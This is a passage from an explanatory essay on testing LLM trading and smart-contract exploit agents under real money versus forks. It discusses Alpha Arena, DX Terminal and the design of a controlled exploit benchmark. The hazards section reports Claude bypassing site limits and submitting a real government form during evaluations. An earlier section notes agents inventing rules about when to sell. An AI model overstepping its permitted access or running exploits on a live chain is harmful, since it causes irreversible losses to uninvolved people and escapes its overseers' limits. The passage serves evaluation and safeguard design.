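Together they lost $17,702, about 30% of the $60,000. The exact figures are uncertain. ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed worse results, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss above 62%.

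Nof1 used real money in Alpha Arena because simulated trading leaves out problems such as orders that don't go through as planned and opponents who know more. But Alpha Arena probably shows little about how markets react to an agent. In one trade, Claude held about $67,000 of bitcoin, bought almost entirely with borrowed money, and an order of that size barely moves the largest cryptocurrency market. Many of the failures Nof1 describes would also have appeared without real money. For example, fees wiped out small gains in early trial runs, and several models read prices in the wrong order even when the prompt explained it.

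Seventeen days is also far too short to identify a good trader. Investors often measure skill by the Sharpe ratio S, the yearly excess return divided by its yearly variability. After T years, the evidence that the return is more than luck is roughly

t = S × √T

and researchers usually want t to be at least 2. A good strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need four years. To reach the threshold in 17 days, it would need a ratio of about 9. Nof1 itself warns that one short season has little statistical power.

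Most agents also lost money in later contests, but the rankings changed. In a later Alpha Arena round, eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests. They lost about a third of the capital and made a profit in only 6 of 32 results (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). DeepSeek was the runner-up in Alpha Arena's first season but had the largest loss, 15.1%, in the six-week test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. The model versions and rules differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the change in DeepSeek's ranking is what one would expect if luck largely decided the rankings.

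Larger live trials give better evidence about behaviour. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded their users' ether on Base for 21 days in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), by the company that ran the market, reports that tests before the launch had already exposed serious faults, such as agents inventing rules about when to sell. Changes to the harness cut the rate of invented rules from 57% to 3%. Contained tests can therefore remove many faults before any money is at risk.

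The same company combined this trial with a later one on Hyperliquid. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43.2% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point within a day, but 49.3% of those, or about one in five of all positions, still closed at a loss. A rule that automatically closed positions at preset prices would have earned 0.39 percentage points more per position, assuming its orders didn't affect the market.

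Barton and colleagues also gave several leading models the same 416 situations from the live record and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. Reusing recorded situations is a cheap way to combine live and contained testing. The live trial supplies realistic situations and every model can face the same ones, but a recorded situation can't show how the market would have responded to a model's decision.

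### The hazards of live access

A live trial can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, with minimal impact. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. In one case, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. An agent with access to both a fork and the live chain could make the same mistake and run an exploit on the live chain, where nobody could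 undo the transaction.

The safest arrangement keeps the private key away from the agent. The agent proposes a transaction, and a separate program signs it only if it stays within a spending limit and goes to an approved contract. An approved contract can call unapproved ones, so the program should first run the transaction on a fresh fork and reject it if it touches anything outside the approved list. Some risk remains because the state could change before the real transaction runs.

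These limits make a planted contract or a small trading account reasonably safe. They would also prevent an agent from searching the live chain for its own targets, so that ability has to be tested on forks. Live trials of exploits are worth running mainly to measure competition, which no sandbox can reliably reproduce.

### An experiment that changes one condition at a time

Peng and colleagues changed several conditions at once, so nobody can trace their zero to a single cause. A better experiment would give the same agents the same contracts under four conditions:

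| Condition | Change from the row above | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean chain | None | Not applicable |
| Still fork | All the other contracts and balances | Agents struggle with unfamiliar code and state |
| Moving fork | Recorded transactions on the live schedule | Agents are too slow or can't adjust their plans |
| Moving fork with rivals | A copying bot, a pause rule and a trader who corrects prices | Others can copy or stop the exploits |

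The score could also rise, because a static fork might offer a loan or another pool to drain that the testers had not thought to put on the clean chain.

Everything else has to stay the same, including hints, time limits and starting money. Agents should start with only enough ether for gas, and the clean chain needs a lender so that access to funding doesn't also differ between conditions. In all four conditions, the agent should rehearse on a private copy and then submit its exploit once to the scored chain. Otherwise, retries would hide the effect of rivals.

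Suitable contracts would be those robbed after every model's knowledge cutoff, with each fork starting a day before the theft. The testers should first run the original attack on the clean chain and the still fork to confirm that the harness can register a success. Cheng and colleagues have released SCONE-bench's harness and data, which a team could build on. They also describe a precedent in ExploitGym, a benchmark for ordinary software in which testers can switch individual security defences on and off.

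With 60 contracts, three agents and eight tries per condition, the experiment needs 5,760 runs. Each exploit case cost Huang and colleagues $2.39 with GPT-5.5, $4.45 with Opus 4.7 and $14.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, the model fees would total about $42,000. Building the moving fork and the rivals would probably cost more than running the agents.

Testing the agent on the same contracts on both forks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an agent exploits 24 of 60 contracts on the still fork and 15 on the moving fork, a drop of 15 percentage points. If it succeeded on 12 contracts only on the still fork and on 3 only on the moving fork, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points, so the drop is probably real. With different contracts in each group, the margin would be over 16 points, and the same drop could be due to chance.

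The testers should report the share of contracts exploited, both for a single try and for the best of eight. They can estimate p by dividing the number of successes with rivals by the number without them, then use it to calculate the expected gain after competition. They should report the median gain as well as the total.

Testers should also break down results by the number of transactions and chains an exploit needs. A random sample would contain too few long attacks for this. If it had only five and an agent succeeded at two, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Testers would have to add more multi-transaction cases and build some two-chain tasks with a tool like Supersim.

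The margins of error should reflect the choice of contracts. Resampling the contracts would show how much the result would change with a different dozen thefts. Cheng and colleagues' 90% interval doesn't show this, because they calculate it by resampling pairs of models and revenues.

The ranking of the agents may stay the same even if their scores fall sharply from one condition to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of alignment tests with a similar result. Some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. If blockchain tests follow this pattern, a cheap still fork would be enough to compare agents, though not to predict what they would earn.

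Testers could then check the simulated rivals with a small live trial. They would plant the same contract on the live chain and on the moving fork where those rivals run, and compare how often the agent gets the money first. If it wins far more often on the fork, the simulated rivals are too weak.
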